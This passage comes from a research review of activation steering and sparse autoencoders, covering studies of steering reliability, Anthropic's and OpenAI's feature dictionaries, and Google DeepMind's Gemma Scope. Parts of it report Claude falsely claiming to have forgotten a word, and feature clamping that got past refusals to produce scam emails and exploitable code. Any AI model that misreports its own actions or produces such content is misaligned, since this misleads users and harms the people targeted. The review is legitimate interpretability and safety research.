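Rimsky and colleagues reported averages over test questions, while Tan and colleagues, mostly at University College London, measured the effect of steering on each question. They used 40 datasets, including those from the CAA paper, and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each input, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer showing the behaviour at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these measurements and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector reduces the preference for that answer instead of increasing it.

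Every behaviour had some inputs with negative slopes, and on several datasets nearly half the inputs had them. An average can hide this, since a vector with a slope of 3 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest still has a positive average slope of 1. Inputs for myopic reward, one of the seven original behaviours, split into two clusters roughly like this, while corrigibility was among the easiest behaviours to steer.

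Part of the variation came from the answer labels, not the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they made the vectors, but steering still often worked better when the answer that matched the behaviour was, for example, B rather than A, or Yes rather than No. The label that worked better differed between datasets. Balancing removes the labels from the vector, but it can't make the model respond to the vector equally under both labels.

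They then made vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with added instructions for or against the behaviour. Datasets that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean an identical ordering). But vectors carried over less well to prompts that changed how the unsteered model behaved, which is a problem because steering is meant to make models do what they normally don't.

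In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis completed in June 2025, Braun (2026) investigated why steering is unreliable. Across 36 multiple-choice datasets, steering was more reliable when the differences from individual contrast pairs were more closely aligned with their average, and when the positive and negative activations lay further apart along the vector. He concluded that CAA fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour or, in terms of the sum above, when the pairs share no common b. This is a general limitation of the method, but users can easily check for it before they steer.

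*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern in individual failures. The most common type, in which the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction, made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the family of tests.

### Other steering methods on other models

Two models are a small sample, and *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36, from 14 families and with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It covered three methods related to CAA, but not CAA itself. DoLa is meant to make answers more factual by comparing a model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier one. Function vectors and task vectors compress a set of worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, into a vector that should make the model do the task without being given any examples.

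The original DoLa paper reported results only on the first Llama family. On one version of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa raised Llama 1 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32%. It made no difference for Llama 3 8B and reduced Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44% to 39%.

For the other two methods, they counted how often the vector recovered at least 90% of the model's accuracy with five worked examples in its prompt. Function vectors reached this threshold in 20% of model-task combinations with their default settings, and in 52% after an extensive search for better settings. Task vectors reached it in 35%.

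These figures don't carry over directly to CAA, which only has to shift a tendency, not supply a whole task. Tan and colleagues had also found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.77. But the wider survey makes it hard to trust any steering result from one or two models. Da Silva and colleagues complained that much of the research behind such methods spreads through blog posts that report exciting results with little formal evaluation, which fairly describes how activation steering began.

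### Retests in 2026

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, retested the seven original behaviours with a stricter design. He used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. For each model and behaviour, he used one set of questions to choose the layer. He then chose the strength that moved the behaviour most without lowering scores on three tests of general ability by more than a set amount. Finally, he tested these choices, unchanged, on new questions.

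On average, steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the questions used for selection and by 0.124 on the new ones, while random vectors of the same size did almost nothing. So CAA's effect on multiple-choice questions is real and doesn't result from choosing the layer on the test set.

Keeping the models' abilities intact was harder. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases. Allowing a loss of one percentage point, Raj found a usable strength in 24 of them, and only 9 still met both requirements on new questions. With three points allowed, 40 cases passed, and with five points, 43 did. Some of the failures under the one-point limit may reflect his cautious statistics rather than real damage. But the settings chosen under the three-point limit lowered scores by an average of 10 points on a mathematics test not used in the selection, though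 that test had only 64 questions and few of the individual drops were statistically clear.

Steering worked least well on free-form answers, which another language model rated from 0 to 4 for the behaviour. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the rating from 2.29 to 1.35, and adding it raised the rating to 2.77. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding the vector didn't increase refusal. The hallucination rating rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. On this evidence, a developer who subtracted the hallucination vector because that worked on multiple-choice questions would have made the model's free-form answers slightly worse.

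*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, testing 500 concepts and measuring a wide range of possible side effects. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage overall. Difference-in-means steering, the calculation behind CAA, did poorly. On the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 on a two-point scale and reduced fluency by 0.26, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and reduced fluency by 0.01. When the team switched from English to four other languages, the concept score rose by as much as before, but the loss of fluency more than doubled. The method's main strength was that it retained much of its effect with only a few training examples.

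Some of this weakness comes from using a simple average rather than from steering itself. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that methods that learn their intervention through training generally offer a better trade-off. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes another way to choose a single direction to add at one layer. When fully tuned, this method beat every steering method it was compared with in all 12 of the paper's tests.

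### How long the checks took

Tan and colleagues' study followed the CAA preprint quickly, within about a year. It cites papers from May 2024, so it came out at least five months after the preprint. Da Silva and colleagues followed in April 2025. Raj's retest, which limited how much ability the model could lose and used fresh questions, came only in 2026. By August 2026, *SteerCheck* (2026) could cite six groups that had reported problems with the reliability of steering or with how researchers evaluate it.

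Openness almost certainly helped others test CAA, but the released code was probably the least important part. A competent programmer can write CAA in an afternoon, because it only requires subtracting activations and averaging the results. The tests depended more on public test questions and on models whose activations anyone could change. Tan and colleagues ran everything on one type of processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, which a university can easily afford. Raj tested the CAA team's claims using refusal and hallucination questions that the team had written and released.

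The early warnings had less effect on how people described the method. Tan and colleagues had already shown that steering vectors could backfire on nearly half the inputs in some datasets. In May 2025, Siddique and colleagues still introduced their toolkit by calling steering vectors a more powerful alternative to prompting or finetuning.

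## Anthropic's feature work, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Small teams did much of the early work on sparse autoencoders, as they did with steering. Anthropic researchers raised the problem in 2022, when they published evidence that neural networks use superposition. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the start-up Conjecture proposed a solution in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Sharkey was later first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

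The team began with artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a real model. They drew random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and mixed a few at a time into artificial activations. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the mixtures alone and checked how closely its dictionary matched the original directions. The match was almost complete, which slightly surprised the team, even though training rewards good reconstruction rather than recovery of the original directions. This result held over nearly a tenfold range of sparsity penalties and for dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true set.

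The results were less clear on a real language model, a small six-layer one that the team had trained on Wikipedia. The team had no true directions to compare against, so it looked for indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes agreed. The results differed too much from those on artificial data for the team to tell whether the features were real. The three researchers published anyway so that others could build on the work in parallel.

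Conjecture's code was proprietary, so others first had to rebuild it. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* provides public code for the artificial-data experiment and mentions two more replications, one of them by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

### The first results on real language models

By September 2023 there was much better evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) studied the residual streams of two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The five authors included Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, a small safety organisation. Others were at the MATS programme, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and EleutherAI, which makes open models. The team relied on donated computing and grants.

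They rated features with a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts, and the feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features of one dictionary, which were in arbitrary order, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one described as being about actions scored −0.11. The negative score means that this last feature tended to be less active where its description predicted more activity.

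On average, the features scored far better than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods. But the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last layer of the smaller model. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that either the autoencoders or the rating method worked less well there, since late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

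They also tested whether the features affected the model's output. They took sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob", and replaced feature values with those from a version that had "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They needed to replace fewer features than principal components to get the same change in the output. But the sparser dictionaries left more error, which limited how closely the output could match the target.

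### *Towards Monosemanticity*

About a month later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a far larger study that used a much smaller model, a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. "Monosemantic" means having one meaning, but neurons usually have several. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

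The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, while Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million to train those for their transplant experiment. Anthropic's headline result was that the 512 neurons could be split into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret.

Anthropic's researchers rated interpretability in two main ways. For features that stood for a clearly defined set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, they calculated how likely those tokens were when the feature was active, compared with the rest of the vocabulary. This test is fairly objective, but as Templeton and colleagues later pointed out, it doesn't work for abstract concepts. The Anthropic researchers also used automated descriptions and predictions, much as Cunningham and colleagues had.

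The study gave good evidence that the method works on a very simple model, but little evidence about whether it works on large ones, partly because a one-layer model has few abstract concepts to find. A typical feature predicted a biology noun after the word "the".

### Choosing the size of a dictionary

Scaling up became a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team, and in May 2024 Templeton and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They had trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than a layer has neurons, so training took less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts.

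Training costs are roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. For a given budget, a team therefore has to choose between a larger dictionary and longer training. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations at smaller budgets and recorded the lowest loss they could reach at each budget. It approximately followed a scaling law:

L ≈ a·C^(−b)

C is the amount of compute used in training, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b were 0.1, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 21%. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as powers of C, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team used this analysis to set the length of the largest run and extended a similar trend to choose its learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.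 That run needed too much compute to repeat many times, so without such trends the team would have had to guess its settings.

The weakness of this approach is that the loss is only a proxy for dictionary quality. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable features, but the team had no independent measure of quality. They acknowledged that they could study how to reduce the loss rigorously without knowing whether the loss captured what they cared about.

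Many features in the largest dictionary were also dead, which the team defined as never switching on in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in dictionary | Share dead | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A dictionary 32 times as large therefore had only about 11 times as many live features. Some "dead" features may simply have been rare, since a feature that switches on once in 100 million tokens would usually fail this test. But Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, so they evidently didn't think most of them were useful.

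The last column illustrates feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. This makes it hard to say how many features a model "really" has, because the answer depends partly on the dictionary's size.

All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving at most 35% as reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues didn't report how well Claude predicted text with the reconstructions in place of its original activations, so it's hard to tell how much this error mattered.

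### What the features responded to

The most famous feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text.

A feature for errors in code is more informative because the team investigated it more thoroughly. The feature activated on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes besides misspellings. Claude produced a false error message when the team forced the feature to three times its usual maximum on correct code. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

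The team had chosen these examples, so for a fairer sample it compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using automated descriptions and predictions by Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model. The features scored significantly better. Cunningham and colleagues had used a harder test, which also compared their features with random directions and older statistical methods.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that measures of dictionary quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score therefore can't by itself show that a dictionary has captured what a model learned. The experiments on the code-error feature are better evidence, because changing the feature changed Claude's output in the predicted way.

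Even a feature that passes this test may miss many instances of its concept. Templeton and colleagues could check whether the text fitted the description when a feature was strongly active, and it generally did. They had more trouble checking whether the feature was active whenever the concept was present. For a safety monitor, the second question matters at least as much, because a monitor that raises no false alarms is still a poor one if it misses most of what it should detect.

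### The features that were missing

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. To find out why, the team checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have a feature. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

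By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of features. If so, compute grows with the square of the number of features, because there are more features to train and each needs more steps. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take 83 times as many features and nearly 7,000 times as much compute.

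The team thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They estimated that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Claude had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods. This is a serious problem for using a dictionary to search a model for unknown dangers, since some dangerous concepts are likely to be rare. It is less serious for concepts that a few common features can express together. For example, a dictionary can represent New York City without a dedicated feature if it has one for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State.

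Templeton and colleagues listed other limits that more computing power would not remove:

- The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how active its features are.
- A model may spread one feature over several layers, and a dictionary trained in the middle can't see the part that comes later.
- The training text contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its customers.
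- The theory of features and superposition had itself had little testing.

### Features related to safety

The team looked for features connected with possible harms and found many, including features for biological weapons, security flaws in code, deception, flattery and the desire for power. It then forced several of them to high values. A feature for unsafe code made Claude write a program with a memory error that attackers can often exploit. A feature for scam emails made Claude write a scam email, which it normally refused to do.

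When the team asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, but a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. The team noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. Raising that feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty had the same effect.

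Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many could plausibly be. They didn't think the features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, since any broad range of training text includes material about liars and killer robots. When they asked Claude about itself, features for artificial intelligence threatening humanity became active. They did not conclude that Claude had malicious goals, and noted that it might use the same features to explain that it is harmless.

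This caution was justified. In the forgotten-word example, the team already knew that the answer was false. Using the feature as a lie detector would require knowing how often it is active when Claude lies and how often it is active when Claude tells the truth, and a single prompt isn't enough to measure either rate.

### Steering with a feature

To steer with a feature, the team forced, or "clamped", its value to a chosen number c and left the reconstruction error unchanged. If the feature's value was fᵢ and its direction dᵢ, the new activation is

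h' = h + (c − fᵢ)·dᵢ

This is ordinary activation steering with the feature's direction as the steering vector, except that the amount added depends on how active the feature already is. If c is 10, a feature at 2 rises by 8 and a feature at 10 doesn't change. CAA adds the same amount in both cases. The team usually had to choose values well outside the normal range to get interesting results, but extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, made Claude produce nonsense.

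Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made Claude claim to be the bridge. Anthropic turned this into a public demonstration, which was online for 24 hours according to its post *Golden Gate Claude*. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, called it "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The demonstration let the public see steering work on a commercial model, but making a model bring up a bridge in answer to almost any question does not amount to useful control over its behaviour. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* described the earlier steering experiments as qualitative.

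Templeton and colleagues ran a small comparison of features and steering vectors. For each of seven features that had steered Claude successfully, they made a steering vector for the same concept from one or two examples and matching counterexamples. Two of the vectors worked about as well as the features, and the other five were not useful for steering.

This is weaker evidence for features than it seems. Templeton and colleagues chose the seven cases because feature steering had worked in them, which excluded any case where only steering vectors worked. They also judged the results by eye and built the steering vectors from very few examples, though CAA already used hundreds. They acknowledged that with more examples, steering vectors might work as well as features or better.

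### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

In June 2024, OpenAI published a similar project, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They used the design that keeps only the K strongest features, so they could set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable penalty.

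Gao and colleagues found changes to training that left few dead features even in their largest dictionaries. If fewer than a quarter of the 16 million features were dead, OpenAI had at least as many live features as Anthropic from a dictionary half the size. The comparison is rough, because the two companies studied different models and may have counted dead features differently, but it suggests that many of the dead features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were avoidable. Like Anthropic, the OpenAI team found scaling laws, which covered both the size of the dictionary and the number of active features.

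Their other main contribution was to measure quality separately from the training loss. They checked whether a dictionary contained features that researchers had reason to expect, whether a description could explain when each feature was active, and whether removing a feature affected only a few of the model's predictions. Together, these checks make it harder for a dictionary to look good merely because it has a low loss, though none of them tests safety.

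### What the companies' resources bought

Anthropic's most obvious advantage was access to a commercial model's activations, but its engineering was probably just as important. If Claude's residual stream had 4,096 dimensions (Anthropic hasn't published the number), the encoder and decoder of the largest dictionary would together contain about 275 billion weights. The team wrote software to split an autoencoder across several processors, shuffle huge collections of activations, coordinate jobs on a computing cluster and display millions of features. It also regularly reran a standard set of dictionaries to catch accidental regressions. Working out the scaling laws also required many training runs whose only purpose was to plan larger ones.

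*Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, compared with 24 on *Towards Monosemanticity*, nine on the OpenAI paper and five on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Templeton and colleagues did not disclose their spending, computing power or working hours. They thanked the teams that trained Claude and ran the cluster, so the author list leaves out much of the labour. The project can't have been cheap, but nobody outside the company can calculate its cost per useful feature.

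The companies also drew on people who had worked on these ideas elsewhere. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the September 2023 paper, and Monte MacDiarmid, who had helped write the forum post on steering GPT-2-XL, co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

Anthropic let outsiders browse its features and the texts that activated them, and it published enough about its method for others to use it on open models. But it kept Claude's weights and the dictionaries private, so outsiders couldn't run their own texts through a feature to see how often it missed its concept, or repeat the seven comparisons with properly made steering vectors. Gao and colleagues released their code and a set of dictionaries for open models, so others could check the method but not the results on GPT-4. To test large dictionaries properly, outsiders needed dictionaries for a capable model they could run themselves. Google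 DeepMind released these later in 2024.

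## Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders given to everyone

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, Google's family of small open models. In an earlier progress update, the company's interpretability team had said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team had also used sparse autoencoders to break down the steering vectors of Turner and colleagues into features. It found the vectors highly interpretable and could build better ones from features in some cases, but struggled in others.

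Lieberum and colleagues released the collection because they thought training costs were limiting what researchers outside industry could attempt. Most work on modern models had also covered only a single layer. Anyone can download Gemma Scope and use it for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the source.

### What the release contained

The team trained dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. Each layer has dictionaries for three places: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token by itself) and the residual stream after both. Each of these 204 places has dictionaries of at least two sizes. The smallest dictionaries have 16,384 features and the largest have about a million. The team covered only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

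The main release has more than 400 sparse autoencoders, each trained on 4–16 billion tokens, with over 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder at several levels of sparsity, so the full release has over 2,000 sets of weights. The 30 million figure counts only one version of each autoencoder, and they warn that many of the features probably overlap.

Covering every layer matters for circuit analysis, which traces how features in one layer produce features in later ones. A dictionary for only the middle of a model, like Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet, can't show how the model arrived at a feature or how later layers use it.

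The project also required a lot of engineering. Storing 8 billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes in all, which Lieberum and colleagues compare to roughly a million copies of the English Wikipedia. Keeping activations on disk for 10–100 days was still at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Because sparse autoencoders are small, they process data very quickly during training, and reading from disk can easily become the bottleneck. The team therefore had several training jobs share one stream of activations.

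### JumpReLU

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes JumpReLU, the design behind Gemma Scope. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ. It returns the encoder's value z for that feature if z is above θ, and zero otherwise. Suppose z is 0.3 when a concept is absent and 2 when it is present. An ordinary ReLU keeps the 0.3, which is a false alarm. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.5 removes the false alarm but also cuts the 2 to 1.5, which understates the concept's strength. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 2 unchanged. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the number of active features, so understating their strength no longer reduces the penalty.

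The threshold θ is hard to train. For a given activation, moving θ slightly almost never changes which features are on, so ordinary training gives no signal about which way to move it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how the average loss would change as θ moves, using the cases where z falls very close to θ. The threshold rises if features that only just pass it reduce the reconstruction error by less than λ, and falls if they reduce it by more.

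On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as accurately as OpenAI's design, which keeps the K strongest features, and often slightly better. They also took less computation to train, because they don't have to sort the features by strength. Human raters found features from the two designs about equally interpretable. But a few JumpReLU features were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, there were fewer than 80 of them, or less than 0.06%.

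These gains are modest, and they concern reconstruction, not usefulness. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that researchers hadn't agreed on how to measure the quality of a dictionary. For instance, they found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version, judging by how well the model still predicted text. But Kissane and colleagues had found that dictionaries trained on ordinary text lacked a good feature for refusal, and this test could easily miss such a gap. Lieberum's team also trained a few dictionaries on the chat model itself, but used ordinary documents presented in the chat format, not real conversations.

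### What a feature costs

Lieberum and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Nobody has published a comparison with the compute needed for steering vectors, so the following is a rough calculation. It uses the common approximations that a model performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads and about six for each token it trains on.

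Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is about 6 × 10²². The published dictionary sizes give a similar total. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so a dictionary with 131,072 features has about 940 million weights in its encoder and decoder. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Repeating this calculation for every dictionary, with five levels of sparsity for each, gives close to 6 × 10²² FLOP.

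An ActAdd vector takes almost no compute to make. Turner and colleagues made one by running GPT-2-XL on "Love" and "Hate", each three tokens long with padding and the start marker. Running six tokens through a model with 1.5 billion weights takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

CAA uses a larger model and many more prompts. Rimsky and colleagues used hundreds of contrast pairs for each vector. Assuming 500 pairs and 100 tokens per prompt, the model processes 100,000 tokens, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

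| | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| One ActAdd vector, GPT-2-XL | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| One CAA vector, Llama 2 13B Chat | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Gemma Scope, per feature | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| One dictionary of 131,072 features, Gemma 2 9B | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Gemma Scope, total | 6 × 10²² |

Gemma Scope took about as much compute per feature as a CAA vector, averaged over its 30 million features. But the features can't be produced one at a time, and nobody needs all 30 million. If researchers worldwide used 10,000 of them in total, Gemma Scope would have taken 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per feature used, over 2,000 times as much as a CAA vector. That figure would fall to the level of a CAA vector only after people had used about 23 million features.

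Counting only compute makes the dictionaries look worse than they are, because compute is a trivial part of the cost of a steering vector. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips take 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary with 131,072 features. At this speed, the whole release would take about 260,000 chip-hours, or about $500,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The compute for a CAA vector costs a few cents, but somebody also has to write and check the contrast pairs. If that labour costs $250, and finding and checking an existing feature costs half as much, Gemma Scope breaks even at about 4,000 concepts. These prices are only illustrative, but they show that which method is cheaper depends far more on labour than on FLOP.

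The sum leaves out several other costs:

- **Staff time.** The Gemma Scope paper has ten authors, and their salaries may well have cost more than the computing. Both steering papers also took far more work than making the vectors did.
- **Failed and exploratory runs.** The released dictionaries alone seem to account for nearly all of the published computing cost.
- **Activations.** Running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens takes about three times as much computing as training one dictionary of 131,072 features on the results. Storing the results adds a much smaller cost.
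- **Choosing a layer.** Rimsky and colleagues tried every layer in both directions on 50 questions per behaviour. With 40 layers and 100 tokens per question, this takes about four times as much computing as making the vector.
- **Describing features.** Labelling millions of features takes further work or computing.

### Paying once and sharing

The economic case for Gemma Scope is that one group trains the sparse autoencoders once, and everyone else only has to find the features they need. A large group can also train many autoencoders with less compute than many small groups would need to train one each, because a single run of the model supplies activations for every layer, size and level of sparsity.

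How much the release saved people depends on what they would have done without it. By the calculation above, training one dictionary with 131,072 features takes about a day on eight chips, plus the computing needed to generate the activations. A well-equipped university group could manage that, so a group that needed only one layer of Gemma 2 9B saved some money and a lot of trouble. But hardly any such group could have trained dictionaries for all 42 layers, so the larger benefit is probably the research that nobody outside a big company would otherwise have tried.

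A shared collection also lets researchers check one another's claims. If one team reports that a feature detects false statements, another can run its own texts through the same feature. Lieberum and colleagues encouraged such checks in their list of open problems, which included testing whether dictionaries find a model's "true" concepts, comparing feature steering with steering vectors, and improving performance on real tasks "compared to fair baselines".

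Sharing one set of dictionaries has two drawbacks. First, a flaw in how the team trained them can affect every paper that uses them, so agreement between those papers is weaker evidence than it seems. Second, someone has to train new dictionaries for every new model. The ones for Gemma 2 don't describe the activations of Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025. Steering vectors have the same problem, but remaking one takes minutes.

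### Who used it

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, let people look through Gemma Scope's features without writing code or downloading weights. Joseph Bloom, Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges helped Google DeepMind build an interactive demonstration there, along with learning materials and pages showing the texts that activate each feature. This division of labour suited both sides, since a small team could build the website but not train the dictionaries.

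In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of a second release, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the first had made possible safety research on studying hallucination, identifying secrets that a model knows, and training safer models. Researchers also used Gemma Scope in AxBench, a test of steering methods. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, ARENA, a course for people entering alignment research, used the 2024 autoencoders in its teaching materials.

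This is good evidence that people used Gemma Scope, but weak evidence that it made any model safer. The company chose the three safety examples itself and didn't report how the dictionaries compared with simpler methods in those cases.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first release, and training over a trillion parameters. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

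McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they also trained transcoders in response to a surge of work on circuits. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation it is given, while a transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. With transcoders, a researcher can follow the connections from features in one layer to features in another instead of tracing them through thousands of neurons. The team also gave some transcoders a direct linear path from input to output, which reduced their error because these transcoders no longer had to use features for the linear part of the calculation.

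Some calculations span several layers, so McDougall and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each layer's features help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. These need a lot of computing resources because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of layers. A 20-layer model needs 210 decoder matrices instead of 20. To make training more manageable, they computed only with active features, split the weights across many chips and started from dictionaries already trained for single layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

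They also changed how they trained the dictionaries, partly to fix faults in the first release, such as feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for American cities and another for San Francisco. Using both on a text about San Francisco incurs the sparsity penalty twice, so training may keep the general feature off whenever the specific one is on. Anyone using the general feature to detect American cities would then miss San Francisco without knowing it.

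Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, reduces this problem. It requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation on its own, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The early features have to work without the later, more specific ones, so they stay general. The team also penalized features that were active too often, and found that a strong penalty could eliminate those active on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat models, it finetuned the dictionaries on Gemma's responses to real users' prompts, which worked clearly better than using ordinary documents put into the chat format.

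By the time these improvements came out, the team had made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after its own disappointing tests. Google DeepMind acknowledged this in the announcement but still hoped the tools would help others. This is reasonable, since a method can be a poor subject for further research and still be a useful tool, especially for outsiders who can't afford to make it themselves. The largest release of dictionaries is therefore not evidence that its makers had grown more confident in the method.

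McDougall and colleagues were still interested in circuits and in practical tasks such as finding out why a model behaves strangely, but they were less excited about new designs for sparse autoencoders. Their list of open problems leaves out the 2024 section on improving sparse autoencoders and the question of whether dictionaries find a model's "true" concepts. In place of that question, they ask whether there are practical tasks on which researchers can compare sparse autoencoders with simple baselines, and how well the autoencoders do.

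## AxBench, where both methods took the same test

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the first benchmark to compare steering vectors and sparse autoencoders directly with each other and with prompting and finetuning. The researchers, mostly at Stanford University, tested about a dozen methods on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had already released.

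### How the benchmark works

The team took its concepts from Neuronpedia, where a language model had already labeled each Gemma Scope feature. It drew 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 in the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 in the larger one. This helps the sparse autoencoders because every concept has a matching feature, at least in name, which wouldn't be true of an independent list. But if a label is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on a concept it doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels could have hurt the sparse autoencoders' results.

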